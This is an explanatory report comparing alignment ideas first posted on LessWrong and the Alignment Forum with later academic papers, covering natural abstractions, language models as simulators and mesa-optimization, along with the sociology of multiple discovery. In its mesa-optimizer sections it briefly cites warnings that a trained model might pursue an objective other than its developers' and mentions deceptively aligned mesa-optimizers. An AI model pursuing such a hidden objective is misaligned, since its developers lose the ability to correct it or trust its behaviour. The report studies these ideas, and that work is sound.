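# Alignment ideas from online forums and their counterparts in academic machine learning

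## Two research communities and three look-alike ideas

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. Much of its early theory appeared as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked public websites ("the forums"). Some of those ideas have close counterparts in academic machine learning, which studies how programs learn from data. The academic versions came out later, in papers with reference lists and usually experiments.

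The three best-known pairs concern whether different AI systems end up with the same concepts, whether a language model is something that plays characters, and whether a trained network can run a learning process of its own. In each pair, the forum writers may have had the idea early, the two groups may have reached it separately, both may have drawn on older work, or one may have borrowed from the other. The ideas may also be similar mostly in wording.

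### The forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. His writing also attracted readers who cared about AI, and the site has carried AI discussion ever since. According to LessWrong's FAQ, opening an account requires a username, an email address and a password, and takes less than thirty seconds. Members don't have to give their real names, and one of the posts discussed below was published under the name "janus". They can write on practically any topic. Moderators review every new post and can reject newcomers' contributions, but they check for spam and fit with the site, which is a much lighter test than peer review.

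Readers judge quality afterwards, by commenting and voting. An upvote officially means that the reader wants to see more posts like it, which is not quite the same as thinking the post is correct. Votes from well-regarded users count for more. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to highlight and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

The Alignment Forum is narrower. It opened to the public on 29 October 2018 after a two-month trial (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). The LessWrong team runs it on the same database as LessWrong, and everything posted there also appears on LessWrong. According to the forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, 50 to 100 people can post directly. Everyone else can submit work for review or post on LessWrong, where a member may promote it to the forum. In roughly the forum's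 first three years, several hundred researchers contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments.

EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* reproduces a passage by the Alignment Forum's founders about why they chose this format. They wrote that twenty years earlier they might have built a conference or a journal, but they expected an online forum to offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. Peer review here means public votes and comments after publication. The Alignment Forum vets members and submissions heavily and holds them to a higher standard than LessWrong does, but it does not require finished papers. A post can be a finished argument, a first attempt at one, or a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab. Authors usually credit earlier work with a link in the text, if at all, and few posts end with a formal list of references.

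### Academic machine learning

In academic machine learning, a paper usually begins as a preprint, a public draft that no referee has yet approved. The researchers also submit it to a conference, where reviewers decide whether to accept it. Conferences have roughly the standing here that journals have in most sciences. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), for instance, appeared as a preprint in December 2022 and in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. The same conference accepts position papers, which argue for a view. One of these, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), is central to the first pair. It combines a survey of earlier findings and some new measurements with a conjecture about where the trend is heading.

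Every such paper carries a reference list. For example, *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) lists a preprint called *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers*, with its authors' names and a date of September 2023. These lists show whom the authors chose to name, but not everything they had read.

Neither system suits all alignment research. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of a new peer-reviewed journal, argue in their announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, that conferences lack the right reviewers for some of this work and move too slowly. They say preprint servers and forums avoid those problems but generally don't provide quality certification or institutional legitimacy. They want to publish research that deserves stricter review than a blog post gets but is a poor fit for a machine learning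 conference. Much early forum theory would match that description.

### People who belong to both

The two communities overlap, so an agreement between them can't be assumed to be two separate findings. The AI Alignment Forum lists DeepMind, OpenAI and university-based centers among its members' employers. Its recommended introductions to the field include one by Rohin Shah of DeepMind and another by Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's language model alignment team until 2021.

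The texts in the three pairs show the same mixing. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) with MIRI's support and thanked Christiano, Shah and many others for comments on drafts. Von Oswald and colleagues, who worked at ETH Zürich and Google Research, cite that paper. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds list DeepMind, Imperial College London and the research group EleutherAI as their affiliations in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), and they cite janus.

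Forum ideas also spread through podcasts and blogs. John Wentworth, who developed the forum idea in the first pair, explained it at length in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP. The blogger Scott Alexander explained the forum idea in the third pair to general readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022). Both came out months or years before the academic papers with similar ideas. A researcher who had never read either forum could have picked up the idea from a podcast or a colleague, so a claim that two groups worked independently needs separate evidence.

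### Four notions from machine learning

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its **weights**.

A **representation** is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for a given input. Suppose a small network turns a photograph of an oak into (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), a birch into (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and a truck into (0.1, 0.9, 0.8). The oak is then 0.14 from the birch and 1.2 from the truck. A second network might produce (5, −2), (5, −1) and (−3, 4) for the same photographs, which puts the oak 1 from the birch and 10 from the truck. The two networks produce different numbers, in lists of different lengths, but both place the oak much closer to the birch than to the truck. This is called representational similarity. Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a human concept can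 sometimes be located among them. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth observed that in whole classes of networks "tree" corresponds to a single neuron, or to one direction in the space of a few neurons' activity.

**Gradient descent** is the standard way to set the weights. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and each step of training nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a network has one weight, w, and predicts y = wx, and its only training example has x = 2 and y = 6. With the loss ½(wx − y)², each step changes w by −η(wx − y)x, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If w starts at 1 and η is 0.1, the prediction is 2, the loss is 8, and the first step adds 0.8 to w. At w = 1.8, the prediction is 3.6 and the loss is 2.88. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training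 a large network works the same way, but with billions of weights.

**Next-token prediction** is the task on which developers first train a language model. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "She put the kettle on the" it might give "stove" 60 percent, "table" 10 percent and "moon" almost nothing. To write text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Shanahan and colleagues describe the task as estimating how a passage would continue if it came from the same source as the training text. That text includes novels, interviews and screenplays full of dialogue.

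**In-context learning** is a model's improvement at a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. A capable language model given the line "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →" will probably continue with 12, having picked up the rule "multiply by three". Gradient descent found the same rule in the example above by moving the weight from 1 toward 3. Since the language model's weights stay fixed, the learning must happen inside the network's ordinary computation.

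### The three pairs

In the first pair, the forum idea is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A natural abstraction is a compact summary of part of the world, such as "tree", that many different learning systems would come to use. Wentworth used the idea in *Alignment By Default* and laid out a program of experiments and theorems to check it in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (April 2021). The academic counterpart is the *Platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues, who argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve.

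Janus posted "Simulators", the forum half of the second pair, in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The post describes the language model as a simulator and each character it produces as a simulacrum. In the Astral Codex Ten essay *Janus' simulators* (2023), Alexander gives the example of a model that will speak as George Washington or Darth Vader on request but is neither of them. Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbots in terms of role play and also use the words "simulator" and "simulacra". They released their paper as a preprint in May 2023 and published it in *Nature* that November.

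The third pair shares the term *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained model that itself runs an optimization process with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues coined it in June 2019 in a text published both as a paper and as a *sequence*, the forums' term for an ordered set of posts. Three and a half years later, von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on simple number-fitting problems. They reported that the trained networks solved these problems by something very close to gradient descent on the examples in their input, and called such networks mesa-optimizers. They also acknowledged a parallel paper by Akyürek and others on the same hypothesis.

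| Subject | On the forums | In academic machine learning | Gap between first texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | *Alignment By Default*, 2020; Wentworth, April 2021 | Huh and colleagues, July 2024 | About four years |
| Models that play characters | "Simulators", by janus, September 2022 | Shanahan and colleagues, preprint May 2023, *Nature* November 2023 | Eight months |
| Optimization inside a trained model | Hubinger and colleagues, June 2019 (paper and sequence) | von Oswald and colleagues, December 2022; *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers*, September 2023 | Three and a half years |

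### Why the resemblance matters

Forum writers often theorized well ahead of the evidence. Alexander recalls that the pioneers of alignment deliberately started the field before any AI worth aligning existed, to give their successors a head start. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth called the hypothesis an empirical claim and admitted that the tools to test it did not yet exist. One reader complained in the comments that the post left unclear what would count as success or failure. Two years later another forum post, *Natural Abstractions*, supplied formal proofs for several of Wentworth's theoretical results and criticized his research program's progress and methods. Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood.

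If academic researchers later confirmed a forum claim as its author stated it, that is some reason to take the forums' untested claims more seriously, but a match in vocabulary alone is not. This matters because people draw conclusions about safety from these ideas. Wentworth expected alignment to be dramatically simpler if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true, since AI systems would arrive at roughly the concepts that humans use. Anyone who reads the Platonic representation paper as confirmation may therefore worry less. The third pair may make readers worry more. Hubinger and colleagues warned that a mesa-optimizer might competently pursue an objective different from the one its developers trained it on, and if in-context learning is mesa-optimization in their sense, the warning already applies to language models in everyday use.

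Academic careers depend on publications and citations, and a forum post brings its author little of either, especially if the author is pseudonymous. When an academic paper repeats a forum idea without citing the post, the person who had the idea first loses credit. Forum readers who announce that academia has finally caught up can be just as unfair, since the idea may be older than the forums. For example, von Oswald and colleagues trace the idea of a network that learns a learning algorithm back to papers from 1987.

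## Telling prescience, parallel discovery, borrowing and loose analogy apart

When a forum post resembles a later academic paper, people usually want to know who had the idea first. It matters as much whether the post and the paper make the same claim, whether the idea could have traveled from one group to the other, and whether the claim is true. Sociologists have studied these questions for about a century, mostly in the natural sciences, and much of what they learned applies here.

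### Research on simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The best-known cases of this kind include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications at nearly the same time.

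In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert K. Merton built a theory on such cases. He called a discovery a *multiple* if several scientists make it independently and a *singleton* if only one does. Merton thought singletons, rather than multiples, needed explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Henry Cavendish, for instance, died leaving many discoveries unknown, and other scientists made them again. On this view, a singleton is a discovery that others would also have made if the first discoverer had not published it. As the historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes the argument, if Darwin had not made his discovery first, someone else would have.

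The theory is hard to test, because when only one person makes a discovery, it is always possible to claim that others would have made it if they hadn't been beaten to it. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out that lists of multiple discoveries show that they can happen but not how often, since the people who compiled the lists didn't try to survey all ideas.

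Clancy reviews several attempts to measure how often parallel discovery happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on, which suggests that about 2.5 percent of projects end that way. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, study structural biology, where a shared database shows when two teams were racing for the same result. Clancy reports that an earlier paper of theirs found multiple independent discoverers for 2.9 percent of proteins. For US patents, Clancy's estimate is 0.02 percent.

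If an idea has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of being discovered by someone else, it is somewhat more likely than not that nobody else will publish it within twenty years, so rediscovery is far from inevitable. However, important ideas attract more people. If their chance is 10 percent a year, a figure Clancy uses for illustration, only 12 percent of them would still lack a second discoverer after twenty years.

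In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) take a view closer to Merton's. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced their own most-cited reference, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They treated papers that displaced the same reference as multiples. Alonzo Church's 1936 paper and Alan Turing's 1937 paper form such a pair, since both reworked a 1931 result by Kurt Gödel. A few references had many such successors, far more than if discoveries were rare, independent events with the same average rate. This is good evidence that discoveries cluster around certain problems, but weaker evidence that people keep making the same discovery, because two papers can displace the same reference and still make different claims.

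Machine learning has its own cases of parallel discovery. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), the architectures that dominated the field in the 2010s came out of several labs almost at once, after a long dormant period. The paper attributes this to the next steps available in a field, which limit where anyone's search can lead, so very different people arrive at the same ideas.

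### The five verdicts

*Prescience* means that someone stated a specific claim before others did, could not have taken it directly from earlier work, and turned out to be right. *Parallel discovery* means that two groups reached the same claim and neither learned it from the other. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, defines parallel discoveries as both independent and simultaneous. Simultaneity is too strict a requirement for the pairs in this report, where the gaps run from eight months to about four years. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also counted cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery made years earlier.

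*Common inheritance* means that the ideas resemble each other because both groups drew on an older source. *Borrowing* means that one group took an idea or a word from the other, with or without acknowledgment. In a *loose analogy*, the two ideas share an image or some vocabulary, but one could be true and the other false.

| Verdict | Do both make the same claim? | Where did the resemblance come from? | Does it matter who was first? | Must the claim be true? |
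|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescience | Yes | Any route | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel discovery | Yes | Neither group learned it from the other | No | No |
| Common inheritance | Not always | An older source that both groups used | No | No |
| Borrowing | Not always | One of the two groups | Yes, since the lender must come first | No |
| Loose analogy | No | Any route | No | No |

More than one verdict can apply to a case, because each verdict is about a different question. A forum writer who was early and right was prescient, whether academics later reached the claim independently or took it from the forum. If one group takes a word from the other and uses it with a different meaning, the case is both borrowing and loose analogy. *Mesa-optimizer*, which von Oswald and colleagues took from Hubinger and colleagues, may be an example. Some verdicts can't be combined, such as parallel discovery and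 loose analogy, because a parallel discovery requires both groups to make the same claim and a loose analogy requires their claims to differ.

Common inheritance is the hardest verdict to apply, because almost every idea builds on earlier ones. The verdict depends on how much of the idea was already in the older source. If the claim was already explicit in that source, both groups inherited it and neither discovered it. If the source contained only an ingredient, each group still had to take the same further step, and the case is a parallel discovery with some common inheritance.

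Showing that an idea is true also takes separate evidence. Independent discovery by two people is some reason to believe a result, and the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton compared it to two people hearing the same voice at once. But Merton notes that scientists have sometimes independently made the same error.

### Darwin and Wallace

Charles Darwin worked out the theory of natural selection in private notebooks in the late 1830s and wrote a long essay on it in 1844, which he did not publish. In 1858, while he was writing up the theory, he received a letter from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist collecting specimens in Southeast Asia, that proposed the same idea (The Generalist Academy, 2019). Darwin's friends arranged for the Linnean Society of London to hear papers by both men that July.

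Darwin and Wallace both claimed, roughly, that members of a species vary, that they produce more offspring than can survive, that those with useful variations survive and breed more often, and that over many generations this process can produce new species. Darwin supported the claim by comparison with animal breeding, while Wallace thought domestic animals were a poor guide to wild ones. If every farm breed returned to its ancestral form once it was set free, that would weaken Darwin's comparison but not Wallace's argument. But the mechanism would be true for both men or false for both, so the likeness between their theories was more than a loose analogy.

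The question of who was first has more than one answer. Darwin thought of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace, but their papers came out together. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, had already published a short account of the same mechanism in 1831. It appeared in the appendix to a book on timber for ships, and neither Darwin nor Wallace knew of it.

Wallace had read Darwin's account of his travels, and Darwin wrote to him in 1857 that he had been working for twenty years on how species and varieties differ. Darwin did not describe the mechanism, so Wallace could not have borrowed it from that letter. Both men had read Thomas Malthus and credited him. His argument that human populations tend to outgrow their food supply was an important part of their theory, but his book did not contain the idea of natural selection.

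This is therefore mainly a case of parallel discovery, with one ingredient inherited from a common source. Later evidence confirmed the theory, so all three men have some claim to prescience, and Matthew's is the strongest if publication is what counts. The only borrowing was the phrase "survival of the fittest", which Darwin later adopted from the philosopher Herbert Spencer at Wallace's urging.

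Darwin still found the question of credit difficult. Merton quotes Darwin's letters to the geologist Charles Lyell. In one, Darwin complained that it was hard to lose "my priority of many years' standing", and a few days later he called it miserable to care about priority at all.

### Five tests

The same procedure works for a forum post and an academic paper:

1. Write each idea as a proposition that could turn out to be false.
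2. Date both, and search for earlier academic versions.
3. Look for channels: citations, shared authors, acknowledgements and shared vocabulary.
4. Look for a situation in which one proposition is true and the other false.
5. Ask how many forum ideas found no academic counterpart.

### Comparing the claims

A proposition needs enough detail that a reader could tell what would count against it. "Different AI systems end up with the same concepts" is too vague, because two people could agree with it and still disagree about which systems it covers, how similar the concepts have to be, and whether it describes current systems or a trend that will continue as systems improve.

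How strictly researchers define "the same idea" also affects how many matches they find. Clancy describes a study of evolutionary medicine by Painter and colleagues, which found that more than one paper introduced the same term in the same year for 5.6 percent of important new technical terms. Bikard, whose method appears in *Idea Twins*, required that later papers repeatedly cite two works together in the same parenthesis. He found 10,927 such pairs in a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, or about 0.03 percent, although many papers in the database could never have met the requirements. The fields and methods differ too much to compare the two rates directly, but they clearly measure different kinds of match.

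Once both claims are written out, we can look for a case in which one is true and the other false. For example, one person might claim that the thermometers in a city agree more closely every year, and another that they are getting closer to the true temperature. If every household bought the same faulty model, which reads two degrees too high, the first claim would be true and the second false. Similarly, the claim that neural networks increasingly agree with one another may be true even if the claim that they arrive at human concepts is false.

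Sometimes one claim implies another, but not the reverse. If all the thermometers became exactly right, they would also agree, so evidence that they are accurate also supports the claim that they agree. Evidence that they agree gives much weaker support to the claim that they are accurate, because they could all share the same error. Similarly, if the forum version of an idea is the stronger claim, an academic result can support part of it and leave the rest open.

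### Dates and channels

The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980 that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. For example, Georges Lemaître derived Hubble's law two years before Edwin Hubble did. As LITFL's *Stigler's Law of Eponymy* explains, Stigler deliberately made his own law another example by crediting the idea to Merton.

Tracing a forum idea means searching past the first well-known version, because an older one may go by another name or have become so familiar that nobody cites it any more. Muller's *A Mertonian Toolkit* explains the second case, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation", as an idea becoming common knowledge in a field while people forget where it came from. Publication dates can also make the work behind a paper look more recent than it is. A research project can take a year or more, so a paper that comes out eight months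 after a forum post may have been started before it.

How an idea spread is harder to establish than when it appeared. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026), a survey of one body of mathematics that turned up in many fields, offers a useful scale for grading independence. Its highest grade is "independent derivation". "Qualified independent" covers cases with some exposure to the idea, and "empirical precursor" covers observations that came before the theory. Power-grid research gets the highest grade, but machine learning gets only "qualified independent" because related ideas were already in circulation. The survey counts between six and twelve convergent discoveries, depending on how strictly independence is defined.

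Shared authors are the simplest channel to check, because two texts with overlapping authors are not independent discoveries. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) examined ten landmark papers on which two measures of originality disagreed most. All ten were part of a simultaneous breakthrough, but in some of these cases the same authors had published one finding in two papers.

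A citation shows that the later authors knew of the earlier work by the time they finished, but they may have found it after having the idea themselves. A missing citation proves even less, because authors can forget that they have seen an idea before, which is called cryptomnesia. Merton tells how the statistician W. Allen Wallis and a co-author numbered the tables in their 1956 textbook by page and thought the system was new, until an economist wrote to say that a 1932 handbook used it. Wallis realized that the handbook was almost certainly in his office, and that he might have looked at it once and forgotten. Even an author's sincere denial therefore can't rule out borrowing.

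If two groups use the same invented word, such as *simulacra* for a language model's characters, one very likely got it from the other, directly or indirectly, unless both took it from an older source. Different words don't rule out borrowing. The political theorist Gaetano Mosca accused Vilfredo Pareto of taking his theory of the "political class" and renaming it the "elite", and complained that plagiarism is hard to prove in the social sciences because anyone can repeat a concept in other words.

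When two communities continue to have similar interests, there is also some reason to suspect contact between them. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and Clancy reports that the titles of papers from the two sides grew less and less alike until the war ended. If the interests of researchers who can't read each other's work tend to diverge, persistent similarities between ideas on the forums and in academia would suggest that some ideas were passing between them.

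### Counting the ideas with no counterpart

Three striking pairs are impressive only if there were few chances to find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum produced 200 conjectures and each had a 5 percent chance of an academic look-alike within five years, with no special foresight on anyone's part. Luck alone would then produce about ten matches:

200 × 0.05 = 10

If the conjectures are independent, the chance of at least three matches is over 99 percent. Even if each conjecture had only a 1 percent chance of a match, the chance of three or more would be about one in three. Someone who wrote up only the best three pairs could make an ordinary forum look prescient.

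Two hundred is a plausible number for a forum that had about two thousand posts in its first three years. The 5 percent is harder to judge. A rate of 2 to 3 percent a year, like the one in Clancy's calculation, would give 10 to 14 percent over five years, and 10 percent a year would give 41 percent. Look-alikes should also be more common than true duplicates, since they don't have to make the same claim. But Clancy's rates come from established fields with many researchers, and some forum topics had very few academics working on them.

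### Why specific conjectures count for more

An average of 5 percent doesn't show how much conjectures differ in their chance of finding a match by luck. "Neural networks will learn useful concepts" had a good chance of finding one whatever its author knew, but a conjecture that names a mechanism, the conditions under which it operates and a measurable result would rarely find one that way.

A likelihood ratio takes it into account. The ratio is the probability of a match if the author had real foresight, divided by the probability if the author did not. Multiplying the odds of foresight before the match by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. In this example, also with invented numbers, the odds start at 1 to 20.

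| | Vague conjecture | Specific conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match with foresight | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of a match without foresight | 30% | 0.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 100 |
| Odds of foresight after a match | 1 to 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Probability of foresight after a match | 9% | 83% |

The specific conjecture was less likely to find a match in either case, but its match is much stronger evidence because luck so rarely produces one. This holds only if the academic paper matches the claim as the author wrote it. A reader who later loosens the claim to fit the paper has made it vague, so the ratio should fall.

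A channel also weakens the evidence. Suppose there was an extra 5 percent chance that academics would take up the specific conjecture simply because they had read it on the forum. The two probabilities become 25 percent and 5.2 percent, and the ratio drops from 100 to about 5. The author may still have been first and right, but the academic paper's existence is now only weak evidence of foresight. Stronger evidence would have to come from the paper's experiments.

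Misses need to be counted even when conjectures are specific. If all 200 conjectures on the forum were as specific as this one, the chance of at least one lucky match would still be 33 percent. Suppose that foresight is a general ability that gives each of an author's specific conjectures a 20 percent chance of a match. Each miss then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.998, or about 0.8. One match and ten misses leave a ratio of about 11, which is still fairly good evidence of foresight. With one match and 21 misses, the ratio falls just below 1, so the author's record is no evidence of foresight.

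The case for prescience therefore depends on whose record we examine. A writer who made three specific conjectures and saw two confirmed has a strong case, even if the rest of the forum was mostly wrong. A fair count would start from a list of conjectures compiled by someone who didn't know which had academic counterparts.

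## Natural abstractions and the Platonic representation hypothesis compared

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis and "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" both predict that separately built learning systems will organize the world in similar ways. But each hypothesis combines several claims, and short summaries tend to leave out the ones on which the two differ.

### What Wentworth claims

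*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the idea into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains all the information that matters far away from it.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds and machines learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

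A gear, for instance, consists of an enormous number of atoms, but one number, its angle of rotation, is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth expects most physical systems to be like this because noise and chaos destroy detail. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can predict where any of them is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so only these facts still help with later predictions.

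Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and convergence as closer to a mathematical one. He hoped for theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, but in 2021 he wasn't sure what they should be. His proposed final test was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and write them out in a standard form. The hypothesis would pass if the algorithm, applied to the real world, returned objects and concepts that people recognize.

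In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner divided the hypothesis differently in *Natural Abstractions*, because they thought people were conflating two claims. The *universality hypothesis* is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The *redundant information hypothesis* is that a particular kind of mathematics describes those abstractions. The universality hypothesis could be true even if Wentworth had picked the wrong mathematics.

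The universality claim has four parts. First, different systems may each learn only part of a common stock of abstractions, so that one tracks a gear's speed and another its temperature. Second, the stock is roughly discrete, meaning systems track speed and temperature themselves, not arbitrary blends such as three parts speed to one part temperature. Third, any sufficiently general system can learn anything in the stock, just as someone who has never seen snow picks up the concept after a few encounters. Fourth, people and machine learning models both draw on this stock.

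Redundant information is information that many separate parts of a system contain. For example, any small patch of a gear is enough to estimate how fast the whole gear is turning, but the velocity of a single atom can't be worked out from a distant patch. According to the redundant information hypothesis, natural abstractions depend only on redundant information, and most of the information in the universe is not redundant.

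### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's reply

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the universality hypothesis mattered a great deal for alignment but got little support from Wentworth's theorems. None of the theorems implied that different systems would learn the same abstractions, or that these would be discrete. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that small summaries are enough at a distance, but the proofs didn't address their size.

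They also objected to the form of the results. According to Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, for instance, a chain that passes information along will, in the long run, either preserve a piece of information perfectly or lose it completely. This holds only in the limit of an infinitely long chain, but most useful concepts apply over ordinary distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy.

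Another problem is that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always either both on the left of a line or both on the right. Their two positions contain redundant information, since each reveals which side both particles are on, but the redundancy can disappear if we instead describe the particles by their center of mass and the distance between them. Physicists use both descriptions, so it is unclear which one should determine the natural abstractions.

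The most important objection for the comparison with Huh and colleagues is that Wentworth's results all concern how much information a system has, and information theory does not measure how hard that information is to use, which depends on how it is encoded. A one-way permutation, for example, is a scrambling rule that is easy to apply and practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. When people claim that an AI system will share our concepts, they normally mean that we could recognize those concepts in it with reasonable effort.

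Wentworth conceded much of this in the comments. He agreed about infinite limits and about encoding, which he had been working on for the past month, and said he had been a bit overexcited when he called the claim about small summaries proven. He disagreed about the choice of variables. Physical influences are local, and he thought this gave a strongly preferred way to divide the universe into variables. The critics doubted it, since the center of mass of many particles seemed to them a perfectly reasonable variable.

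Wentworth and his critics also disagreed about method. The critics worried that nearly two years had passed since the project's announcement without a major experiment, even though Wentworth considered the hypothesis mainly empirical. He answered that he had run simple checks on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, and that he wanted to find the right answers quickly and make them defensible later. For the same reason, he avoided adding formal detail until he knew which formalism was right. This is a reasonable way to explore an idea, but it meant that in 2023 the hypothesis had no precise version to confirm.

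### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) gave a definition that allows approximation and does not require infinite chains. A *latent* is a quantity, such as the bias of a die, that is not observed directly but is used in a model to explain observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, for example of two different places. A latent Λ is a *natural latent* of X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions.

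**Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂.

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

**Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, or nearly enough.

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about Λ, in bits, and ε is a small number that is zero in the exact case. Mediation can also hold approximately.

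Suppose a machine tosses a coin and prints the result, H or T, on two tickets. It then adds a separate random digit to each, so the tickets might read H7 and H2. The letter is a natural latent of the two tickets because either ticket alone shows it, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about one ticket by seeing the other.

Other candidates for Λ fail. If Λ is everything on the first ticket, mediation holds but redundancy fails, because the second ticket doesn't reveal the first ticket's digit, 7, which leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty. If Λ contains nothing, redundancy holds trivially but mediation fails, because one ticket's letter is still predictable from the other's. The natural latent therefore contains exactly what the tickets share. If the machine misprinted 1 percent of the letters, independently on each ticket, the coin toss result would still be an approximate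 natural latent, with ε about 0.08 bits.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motions in one chunk give us almost no further information about those in a distant chunk. Similarly, we can estimate a die's bias from either of two batches of 500 rolls, and once we know the bias, the rolls in one batch don't help us predict those in the other.

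The main theorem is about translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

This result is precise but narrower than the convergence claim. A natural latent doesn't always exist. The heights of a father and his son are related, but neither height is enough to work out the genes they share, so the obvious candidate fails the redundancy condition. The theorem also leaves open whether a learning system will use natural latents where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition, which they have not proved, is that it often will, because a natural latent is the smallest quantity that connects the two observations,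 and a system with limited room for information has reason to store the smallest one.

The encoding problem also remains. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, a translation exists in principle, but it could be very hard to compute.

### What Huh and colleagues claim

Huh and colleagues argue that networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". This is a model of how often events in the world occur together. They call the endpoint the *platonic representation*, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the events that produced them are outside the cave.

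They compare networks by their kernels. If f(x) is a network's representation of an input x, the kernel is

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For the small network in the introduction, which represented an oak as (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and a birch as (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), this gives 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.90. The kernel is 0.58 for birch and truck and 0.50 for oak and truck. The other network in that example gives 27, −19 and −23 for the same pairs, so both networks rank the three pairs in the same order. Huh and colleagues predict that such agreement will increase as networks become larger and more capable.

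They propose three pressures toward convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten. As developers train networks on more tasks and data, the networks have fewer ways to succeed, so they are more likely to succeed in the same way.
- **Capacity.** If one representation is best, a small network may be unable to express it and will settle for some nearby substitute. Two small networks can settle for different ones. Large networks are more likely to reach the best one, even if their architectures differ.
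- **Simplicity.** A large network could also fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways, which would pull networks apart. But deep networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

None of these arguments has been proved for real networks. The capacity argument, for example, assumes that a single best representation exists and that different training objectives at least roughly share it.

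### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues prove a convergence result for an idealized world. They present the representation in that result as one candidate for the platonic representation.

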